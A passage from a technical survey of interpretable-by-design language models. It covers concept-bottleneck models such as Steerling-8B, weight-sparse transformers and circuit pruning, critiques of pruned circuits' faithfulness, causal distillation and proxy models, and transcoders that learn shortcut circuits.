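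This method treats a correction as evidence. If bone spurs usually occur with narrowing, correcting the network to show that spurs are present should also raise its estimate that there is narrowing. That is sensible for a doctor who wants a better diagnosis, but it does not answer the causal question of what the network would do if only the spurs changed, because the correction also changes other inputs to f.

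### Language models with a concept layer

No concept list could cover everything a language model writes about, so these models need some unlabelled channel. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model, CB-LLM, with such a channel beside its concepts. A second objective trains the channel to contain no information about the listed concepts.

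The company Guide Labs has built a much larger one, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and sets out five conditions its explanations should meet.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | The concepts feed directly into the output layer |
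| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, within a stated margin | Each concept makes a separate, additive contribution to the output |
| Validity | Training included the kind of altered state that the intervention creates | Training hides words and, later, injects concepts |
| Interpretation | The description of each variable matches what it encodes | Training uses labels for over 33,000 concepts |
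| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | Extra losses limit the unexplained part |

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. Madsen and colleagues classify leakage as a failure of interpretation. If a concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender, the explanation can correctly predict what happens when someone changes the concept, even though the label is incomplete.

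Just before the output layer, the model replaces its internal state h with a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, combines the directions of the labelled concepts, each multiplied by how active its concept is. The second, û, does the same for a set of unlabelled concepts three times as large, and the third, ε, is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

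This guarantees agreement when someone changes a concept's activation at that point and leaves everything else fixed. But in practice, Steerling strengthens a concept by adding the concept's direction to the internal state in several earlier layers. Later layers then process the altered state before it reaches the concept layer, so the sum no longer predicts the result exactly.

It also does not rule out leakage. Early in training, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels, partly because relying on predictions lets the model encode other information in them. In a second stage, they gradually reduced this replacement to zero so that training would match normal use, but this also removed a safeguard against leakage. They measured how accurately the model detects concepts and whether the labelled and unlabelled parts are linearly related, but neither measure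 would reveal information about gender encoded in the activation for "sports".

The concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the output by their measure, but this coverage figure includes the unlabelled concepts. It would be the same if the labelled concepts contributed 5% and the unlabelled ones 82.6%. In smaller tests, removing the remainder, ε, raised coverage to 100% by construction, but performance fell enough that they kept ε.

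### Making edited states familiar

Removing a word to test whether it mattered can give a standard language model a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Steerling is trained to fill in words replaced by a special mask token, so inputs with masked words resemble its training inputs.

The model's explanations of which words mattered come from averaging its sensitivity along a straight path from this mask to the word, not simply from comparing the output with and without the word. Madsen and colleagues say that training covers the states on this path. It does cover the two ends, but masking alone never produces the blends of mask and word between them.

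Madsen and colleagues first tried to steer the model after it had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. They added concept directions to its internal states and asked another language model to rate the results from 0 to 2. Steering scored higher than a written instruction for producing the desired concept (1.07 against 0.91) but lower for text quality (0.97 against 1.59). Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. They attribute both the lower quality and the inactive concepts to the absence of such altered states from training.

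They therefore added short phases to the next stage of training. In these phases, they injected each concept at words that expressed it. One loss rewarded the model for activating the injected concept, and another for producing words typical of it. In a comparison of two short runs, these phases raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 and the concept rating from 1.21 to 1.24, with little change on standard benchmarks. Ordinary further training had already raised the concept rating to 1.21, so the main benefit was to quality.

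This result supports training on the edits that people intend to make. But like the corrections in concept bottlenecks, it shows that the model has learned to respond to an edit without showing how much the model relies on the same concept when it writes without edits.

### What interpretability costs in a deployed model

Madsen and colleagues estimated how much the concept layer reduces performance by training smaller models with and without it, across three orders of magnitude of computing power. They describe the loss as a small offset that stays fixed as models scale. However, the fitted rate of improvement was better for the models with concepts. The researchers attribute this to the smallest models, in which the concept layer makes up as much as 89% of the parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling. The comparison therefore shows no loss that grows with scale, but it does not measure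 the size of the loss precisely.

The full-size comparison is between Steerling and other open models, rather than an otherwise identical model without the concept layer. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After a second stage of training on another 150 billion tokens, it solved 44.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Some of its weaknesses had causes other than the concept layer, including too little mathematics and code in the original data and a training schedule that hid too many words.

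Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". A user can see how much the concept "sports" contributed to a word, but the layers that computed how active "sports" should be are as opaque as in any other language model.

Steerling is meant for use, unlike the small networks that researchers train to study an algorithm. Its explanations therefore need to be accurate only for Steerling itself, including on text and tasks that its training did not cover. Later fine-tuning could change what a concept's activation encodes without changing the concept's label, so each new version would need new tests for leakage.

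## Transformers trained with sparse weights

A concept layer makes only one point in a language model readable. Another approach tries to make the whole network easier to read without choosing any concepts or algorithm in advance. Researchers impose only a general constraint, such as having few active neurons or few connections, and then look for the algorithms the network has learned.

### An early attempt: softmax linear units

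Many neurons in language models are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition: a network may represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this at Anthropic by changing the function that each MLP layer applies to its neurons:

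SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger numbers. It leaves a feature carried by one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged, but shrinks one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), to a quarter of its size.

On its own, the SoLU activation function lowered performance as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales activations to a standard average and size, but they came to suspect that it also brought back superposition. For example, SoLU shrinks (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but LayerNorm turns either version into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature spread across two neurons therefore reaches the next layer at full strength, although it looks weak in the activations before the LayerNorm,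 which are the ones the researchers examined.

In a blinded test, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading text that strongly activated it. They counted the neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the new function raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 42% with the new function and 33% with the standard design.

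One researcher then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is what one would expect if the LayerNorm restored hidden features. Elhage and colleagues warned that such features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that people who overlooked them could wrongly think they understood everything. They still considered the change an improvement because they could understand many more features than before.

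They later lost confidence in their measure too, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about its weaker ones, especially when a design favours strong activations with a single meaning. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and later designs impose stricter limits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) keep the eight most active neurons in each MLP layer and set the rest to exactly zero, so no later step can rescale them. A small model with this limit, trained on children's stories, scored 0.866 on an automated test of neuron descriptions, compared with 0.667 for an equally wide model without the limit and 0.5 for guessing.

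### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the number of connections between neurons rather than the number of active neurons. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from every channel of the residual stream. A neuron whose weights are nearly all zero reads from only a few channels, and a person may be able to trace these connections by hand.

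Researchers at OpenAI trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix could keep two weights and the update produced 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, it would keep 0.9 and −0.4. Weights set to zero still received updates, so one could become nonzero again if an update made it large enough to displace another.

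Training starts with all weights in use. The share allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also mildly limited activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero at each point. They added a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights would not have to store this information.

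*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note on the project, describes the need to train special models as a downside that the project accepts in exchange for very clean circuits. The project's main aim was not to design models for deployment.

### How pruning extracts a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They defined circuits in much finer detail than most earlier research, which often treats a whole attention head as one unit. In their circuits, a node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

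Pruning gives each node an adjustable number and keeps the node in the circuit if that number is positive. It freezes every other node at its average activation over the training data. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept),

where c is the price of keeping a node. Because an on-off switch has no useful gradient, the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

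The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, since they still worked when everything outside them was set to its average value. They were also necessary, because ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance. Pruning directly optimises for sufficiency, so the second result is better evidence. But it shows only that the nodes matter to the full model, where they might have a different function than in the isolated circuit.

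### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In one task, a piece of code opens a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the model must close it with the same kind. The published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses one attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value at each token. The head copies more of an earlier token's value when that token's key better matches the current token's query.

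1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at either kind of opening quotation mark, so it detects the mark without identifying its type.
2. Another neuron in that layer is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
4. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
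5. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Suppose, for example, the match between query and key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. Softmax then gives the opening mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the answer.

The network learned this procedure during ordinary prediction training, under a limit on its connections. A researcher could instead have written the procedure as a high-level model and trained a network to follow it. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the network, so these neurons and channels may have other functions too. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on the full training data and found that some, but not all,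 kept a single clear meaning.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. If each opening bracket contributes 1, then after eight tokens a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.25 and a flat list averages 0.125, so a threshold between these values separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the model should misclassify it as flat.

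Gao and colleagues found this error in the full model when lists were long. They also produced the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. The explanation correctly predicted mistakes on inputs unlike those used for pruning, which is strong evidence for it.

### Smaller circuits at a cost in capability

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Size here means the number of edges, which favors the sparse model because, even if both circuits had the same number of nodes, the dense model's circuit would have nearly every possible connection between them.

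Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, probably because those weights can be arranged in more ways. Training on more data improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. On harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work.

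For these reasons, Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) and learn from them which patterns to look for in larger models.

### Readable circuits that the model may not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the original advantage was not just a result of counting edges. The circuits also looked readable, but four tests suggested that they did not describe what the models were doing.

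The first experiment used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder to fit. But if pruning can find a small circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn, it can presumably also find a false one for a real task.

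In another test, Drori compared attention patterns in the full model and the pruned circuit. To choose a pronoun, the full model used a head that attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only at names. The circuit therefore left out how the full model located the name.

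Individual nodes also played different roles in the circuit and the full model. One was negative at female names in the circuit but positive at male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them.

The last test checked predictions on new inputs. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on these sentences, and 81% when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but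 many of the resulting circuits used the second name and almost always failed when the genders matched.

LayerNorm may explain part of the problem. Suppose that ten nodes in the full model each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the whole activation has size 100. After LayerNorm rescales the activation to size 1, the ten nodes together contribute 0.1. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes and the activation's size falls to 10, that node alone contributes 0.1 after rescaling, as much as all ten did before. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its values in the full model, circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the rescaling did not solve the whole problem.

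### Replies to the replication

A commenter on Drori's post called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns changed their behaviour "very crisp", but was surprised that Drori had set the removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, while the commenter's team had usually found that averages did. Drori accepts that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun.

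Another commenter objected that searching a network for a working circuit is like searching random pieces of metal for a usable screw. With enough pieces, the search would succeed, but that would not prove that a screw's shape tells us nothing about its purpose. The commenter compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large random networks contain small ones that learn well. But that hypothesis involves training the small networks further, whereas some earlier research had found subnetworks in random networks that worked without further training. The commenter withdrew the objection.

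A third reply came from work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components. Its author had seen similar failures and suggested that they happen because pruning can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel, like x and −x in the *InterpBench* example.

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate in order to maximize the loss. A faithful circuit should still work under these ablations. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses adversarial ablations in this way to decompose a language model, but not to prune a sparse one.

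### The pruning method and the sparse model

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but draws no conclusion about whether training with sparse weights is promising. The evidence supports this distinction, because three of the tests compare a circuit with the sparse model it came from, and the fourth shows that pruning can fit nonsense. A search over subsets of nodes can produce a mechanism that isn't in the model, much as a flexible alignment map can.

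But the criticism weakens one argument for sparse models, that their circuits are 16 times smaller. This finding depends on pruning, so if pruning finds unfaithful circuits, the true difference could be larger or smaller. Drori therefore suggests repeating the comparison with a more faithful method.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which any node outside the circuit can take any value it has on the training data. But they argued that setting these nodes to their average values was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual states should harm performance much more often than help it. This argument is plausible for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches for the rare combinations that help. The bracket circuit is less open to this objection, because it predicted errors in the unpruned model.

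In a later comparison, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-sparse model with about 27 million nonzero weights. They chose circuit nodes differently, ranking them by their estimated effect on each task. On two of four tasks, ablating the selected nodes barely reduced performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary for the tasks. The ranking may be at fault, since Gao and colleagues had found that learned pruning works much better than a similar ranking. Yan and colleagues also left out the limit on activations and compared the sparse model with their own method.

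### Explaining one weight at a time

A test that doesn't involve pruning gives more direct evidence about the sparse model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They then asked a language model to describe those places with a short program, such as one that checks whether the current token is a number between 200 and 210.

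To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied. If E₀ is the model's normal loss, E₁ its loss with the weight removed everywhere, and E_f its loss when the weight remains only where the description f applies, then

recovery = 1 − (E_f − E₀) / (E₁ − E₀).

They also measured recovery with the weight present only where the description did not apply. A description passes if recovery is at least 75% where it applies and at most 25% elsewhere. It also must not apply to more than half of the text, since a very broad description would be uninformative. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight only where the description applies reduces the increase to 0.0002, recovery is 80%. If keeping it only elsewhere leaves an increase of 0.0009, recovery is 10%. This description meets both recovery thresholds.

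The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new pieces of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
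| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract for the same study, reports higher figures of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The stricter test lowers all the figures but increases the sparse models' relative advantage. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and were trained on the same stories.

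These results support the claim that training with sparse weights makes a model easier to interpret, despite any problems with pruning. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss most passed the strict test. But most nonzero weights did not pass, and a description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. A person who knew when each of a circuit's nine edges mattered would still have to work out how the edges close a quotation.

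### Bridges to an existing dense model

Even a complete understanding of a sparse model helps explain dense models only if they share its mechanisms. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges to an already trained dense model. There is one bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse.

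Training combines the ordinary prediction loss with three others. The first trains the encoder and decoder to predict each model's activations from the other's. The other two penalize hybrid runs whose output differs from that of the dense model running alone. In one kind of hybrid run, the dense model processes the input up to some layer, the encoder converts its activations, and the sparse model finishes the run. The other kind starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

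This holds a bridged sparse model to a stricter standard as a stand-in than a model trained only to imitate another model's outputs, but it does not force the two models to compute in the same way. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which of the two models supplies each one. The hybrid runs include only the combinations that switch between models once.

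Gao and colleagues used the bridges to carry a change from the sparse model to the dense one. They chose a channel in the sparse model that seemed to represent a concept, and recorded its activation a on the given prompt and a′ on a contrasting one. They then changed the dense model's activations by

Δh = α · (a′ − a) · d,

where d is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and α sets the strength, from 0 to 1. They calculated this separately for each token.

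In one example, the channel represented the type of quotation mark. Changing it from double to single greatly raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark. In the second, the channel represented whether a line of code began with a word such as "if" or "while" that requires the line to end in a colon. Changing it on a line that ended in "return True" made the dense model more likely to add a colon, though the effect was smaller than in the first example.

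These results show that the bridges found directions that affect the dense model's answers as expected. They are weaker evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit, because the researchers picked both channels by hand, and the hybrid runs reward a decoder for producing states that lead the dense layers to the right output through any pathway. As with the dormant directions in GPT-2, a change could succeed through a pathway that the dense model seldom uses. A better test would transfer changes to every node of a circuit and check whether the dense model responds as the circuit predicts, while its later neurons stay within their normal ranges.

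Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse and dense models share mechanisms. They predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. Dense models of similar ability also make mistakes on long lists, as they would if they too averaged over brackets. But both findings are about behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes.

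Comparing mechanisms directly gives a less encouraging result. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) started from trained dense models and removed most of the attention links between tokens, while keeping prediction loss close to its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important attention heads were the same before and after. Individual links on ordinary text overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted to simplify the mechanisms rather than preserve them. But it shows that a sparse model can reorganise its computation even when it starts from the dense model's weights and predicts text about as well.

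Researchers may also be able to find sparse structure without retraining a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the computations of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely using MLP neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders. Yan and colleagues approximate a dense model's weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each intermediate unit between A and B then has few connections, and a researcher can ablate it separately.

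Replacing one matrix in GPT-2 small this way produced circuits with fewer connections than those from two other methods that also learn a replacement. The same was true in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small raised the prediction loss to 3.90, and fine-tuning the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44. Fine-tuning took less than 1% of the data used to train a sparse model with a similar loss. But it also changed the weights that the replacement was meant to explain, so circuits in the fine-tuned version need a separate check against the original GPT-2.

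## Interpretable proxies trained to imitate a deployed model

Several methods leave a deployed model unchanged and train a second, more readable model to imitate it. A sparse approximation of GPT-2 is one such proxy, and what a researcher finds in it may not be true of GPT-2. A proxy can match the original's outputs, including on edited inputs. It can also match the effects of changing the original's internal values, and only this kind of match gives direct evidence of how the original works.

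### Distilling a model's responses to swaps

Distillation trains a small student network to imitate a larger teacher, usually by matching the teacher's outputs and some of its activations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, added a loss on interchange interventions. They make the same swap in both networks and train the student to give the teacher's output:

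L(θ) = Σ Loss( T(b | Π(A) ← s), S_θ(b | A ← s) ).

T is the teacher, S_θ is the student, A is a group of the student's neurons, and Π(A) is the group of teacher neurons aligned with A. Suppose the base input is "I ate some ___" and the source input is "The water ___ solid". Each network runs on the base input, but with its middle-layer activations for the second word replaced by those from the source input. If the teacher then fills the gap with "pizza" and the student with "salad", training moves the student towards "pizza". The student serves as the high-level model, so training changes the high-level model to fit the teacher, rather than the reverse.

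Each swap covers about 30% of the words in a sentence. If a swap replaced a whole layer at every word, the later layers would continue the source's run, and the loss would compare only ordinary outputs. A partial swap also tests how the teacher combines information from different words.

The teacher was a 12-layer BERT model. The table shows averages over 15 runs for students whose layers were all aligned with the teacher's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, so lower is better. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

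| Student | Perplexity | GLUE score | Finding names in text (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, standard distillation | 15.69 | 75.80 | 92.12 |
| 6 layers, with swaps | 13.59 | 76.67 | 92.35 |
| 3 layers, standard distillation | 29.51 | 67.42 | 88.89 |
| 3 layers, with swaps | 24.85 | 69.36 | 89.67 |

These gains show that the swaps provide a useful training signal, but not how often the student and teacher agree after new swaps. Someone would need to know that before using the student to explain the teacher. The student is also hard to interpret because it is still a transformer, though with half or a quarter of the teacher's layers.

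Later research moved away from this idea in two directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) looked for an algorithm inside an existing language model, Alpaca, instead of training a student. *Causal Distillation* (2025) reuses the name for a different method, in which a small model learns to reproduce GPT-4's written explanations rather than the effects of internal changes. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) explains the problem with such training. A model that uses its written reasoning to reach an answer and one that adds the reasoning afterwards can produce exactly the same data, so the only way to tell them apart is to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

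### Predicting the effect of a concept

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) trains a proxy to predict how a sentiment classifier would have rated a restaurant review if, for example, the food had been bad instead of good. It uses CEBaB, a dataset of 15,089 texts made up of 2,299 original reviews and versions that people edited to change what the reviews said about food, service, noise or ambiance.

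The proxy P starts with the weights of the classifier N. One loss trains it to match N's output on each original review x. Another uses an edited review x̃, in which concept C has the new value c′:

L = Loss( N(x̃), P(x | H_C ← s) ).

H_C is a block of the proxy's activations reserved for the concept C, and s is any other review in which C has the value c′. For example, the proxy processes a review with good food, but its food block is replaced with the one from a review with bad food. It is trained to output the rating that N gives to the original review edited to describe bad food. Because the swap is the proxy's only information about the edit, training pushes it to store the food rating in that block.

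Wu and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted change in N's output and the change the edit caused. For a classifier based on BERT, the average error was 0.74 for the best earlier methods and 0.45 for the proxy. But a simpler proxy, which received the new concept value as an extra input token and had no internal swaps, also scored 0.45. A proxy can therefore do well on this benchmark by predicting N's behaviour accurately, whether or not it keeps concepts in separate places.

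Neither version is trained to match N's internal behaviour. Every swap happens inside the proxy, and N only supplies outputs on the original and edited reviews. A proxy could predict all of these outputs correctly even if N mixed food and service throughout its layers. The shared starting weights make some similarity plausible, but the loss does not preserve it.

Follow-up research focused on getting better edited texts. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) used language models to write them. *LIBERTy* (2026) builds a benchmark from a fully specified process for generating texts, so changing one concept and rerunning the process gives an exact counterfactual. Human editors can only approximate one, because in changing what a review says about the food they may also change its tone. Both papers improve the evidence about how a model behaves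 on changed inputs, which CEBaB also measures.

### Explaining a classifier in words

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, December 2025) does intervene inside the original model, but only in its last part. It explains frozen classifiers that take both an image and text, such as detectors of hateful memes. The classifier's encoder turns the input into a representation c, and its head, a small network C₁, turns c into an answer. The explainer passes c to GPT-2, which writes an explanation. Another network condenses GPT-2's word scores into a new representation, from which a copy of the head, C₂, predicts the classifier's answer.

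Training adds four losses:

L = L_words + L_answer + L_swap + L_weights.

L_words trains GPT-2 on explanations written or checked by people. L_answer trains C₂ to give the same answer as C₁. L_swap applies the same interchange intervention to a random 20% of the neurons in both heads and compares the results. L_weights pulls the weights of C₂ towards those of C₁.

At test time, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues discard C₂ and show the user only GPT-2's text. The swaps therefore match two heads of identical design, one of which plays no part in the final explanation. They also offer a proof that the complete explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier, but the proof assumes that the language model and the condensing network together reproduce c exactly. Matching the two heads' answers would not ensure exact reproduction, because a head usually gives the same answer for many representations.

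Even if the reproduction were exact, the text could still be inaccurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about a related method, which turns a model's activations into text and then reconstructs the activations from the text. A sentence can contain enough information to identify an internal state but misdescribe what the state does. In *CAuSE*, the sentence and the reproduction are even less closely linked, because C₂ depends on GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, and these scores can carry information that never appears in the sentence.

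The main test changes the representation so that the classifier's answer changes, then checks whether the explainer's answer changes to match. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues combine this agreement and the share of cases in which the explainer gives a usable answer into one score. On this score, the full method beat versions without the swap and weight losses in 10 of 12 comparisons. Adding the two losses raised the score from 10.5 to 52.7 for one meme classifier, but only from 58.8 to 60.4 for one visual question-answering model. They added both losses at the same time, so the gain may not come from the swaps.

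This score also measures the answer rather than the reason for it. When asked whether a picture showed a storm, one classifier said yes, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues infer from this that the classifier relies on a superficial shortcut. That could be right, but the explanation is a hypothesis until someone tests it, which would be easy to do by showing the classifier a colour version of the picture.

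### A transcoder that skips a step

The most widely used proxies today are transcoders, which replace the MLP layers of a language model. A transcoder reads a layer's input and predicts its output using a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The predicted output of layer l is

ŷ_l = Σ W_{k→l} a_k, summed over layers k up to l,

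where a_k holds the features read at layer k and W_{k→l} says what they write to layer l. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. It therefore matches the original's activations at every layer, which is much stricter than matching final outputs, but only in ordinary runs.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested whether this is enough on a network with weights they had set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes "(a XOR b) and (c XOR d)". Here a XOR b is true when a and b differ. The first layer computes

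e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),  
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The network thus has a two-step circuit, from the inputs to e, f, g and h, and then from those to i.

The trained cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, yet it never activated a feature in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and set the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detected pairs that did not differ and corrected the intermediate values.

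A simplified version of the table shows why this works. Let four features copy e, f, g and h, and let another four write directly to i:

t₁ = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), t₂ = ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3),  
t₃ = ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3), t₄ = ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3).

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), t₁ is 4 − 3 = 1 and the others are 0, so their sum gives the correct answer. If only one pair differs, every sum inside the brackets is at most 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer is 0. The table compares the two mechanisms, first on ordinary inputs and then after an interchange intervention that copies e from (1, −1, 1, 1) into the run on (1, 1, 1, −1).

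| Run | e + f | g + h | i in the original | i in the one-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) with e swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the swap distinguishes the original from the one-step version. It changes the answer in the original, where i depends on e, but not in the one-step version, where i depends directly on the unchanged inputs.

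A commenter suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that different circuits can agree on new inputs too. The simplified, one-step version supports their reply, because it matches the original for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two differ on some larger inputs, such as (0, 0, 2, −1), for which the original gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0. Someone who wants only predictions within the usual range could accept the lookup table, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network calculates intermediate results.

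### Why training favours the shortcut

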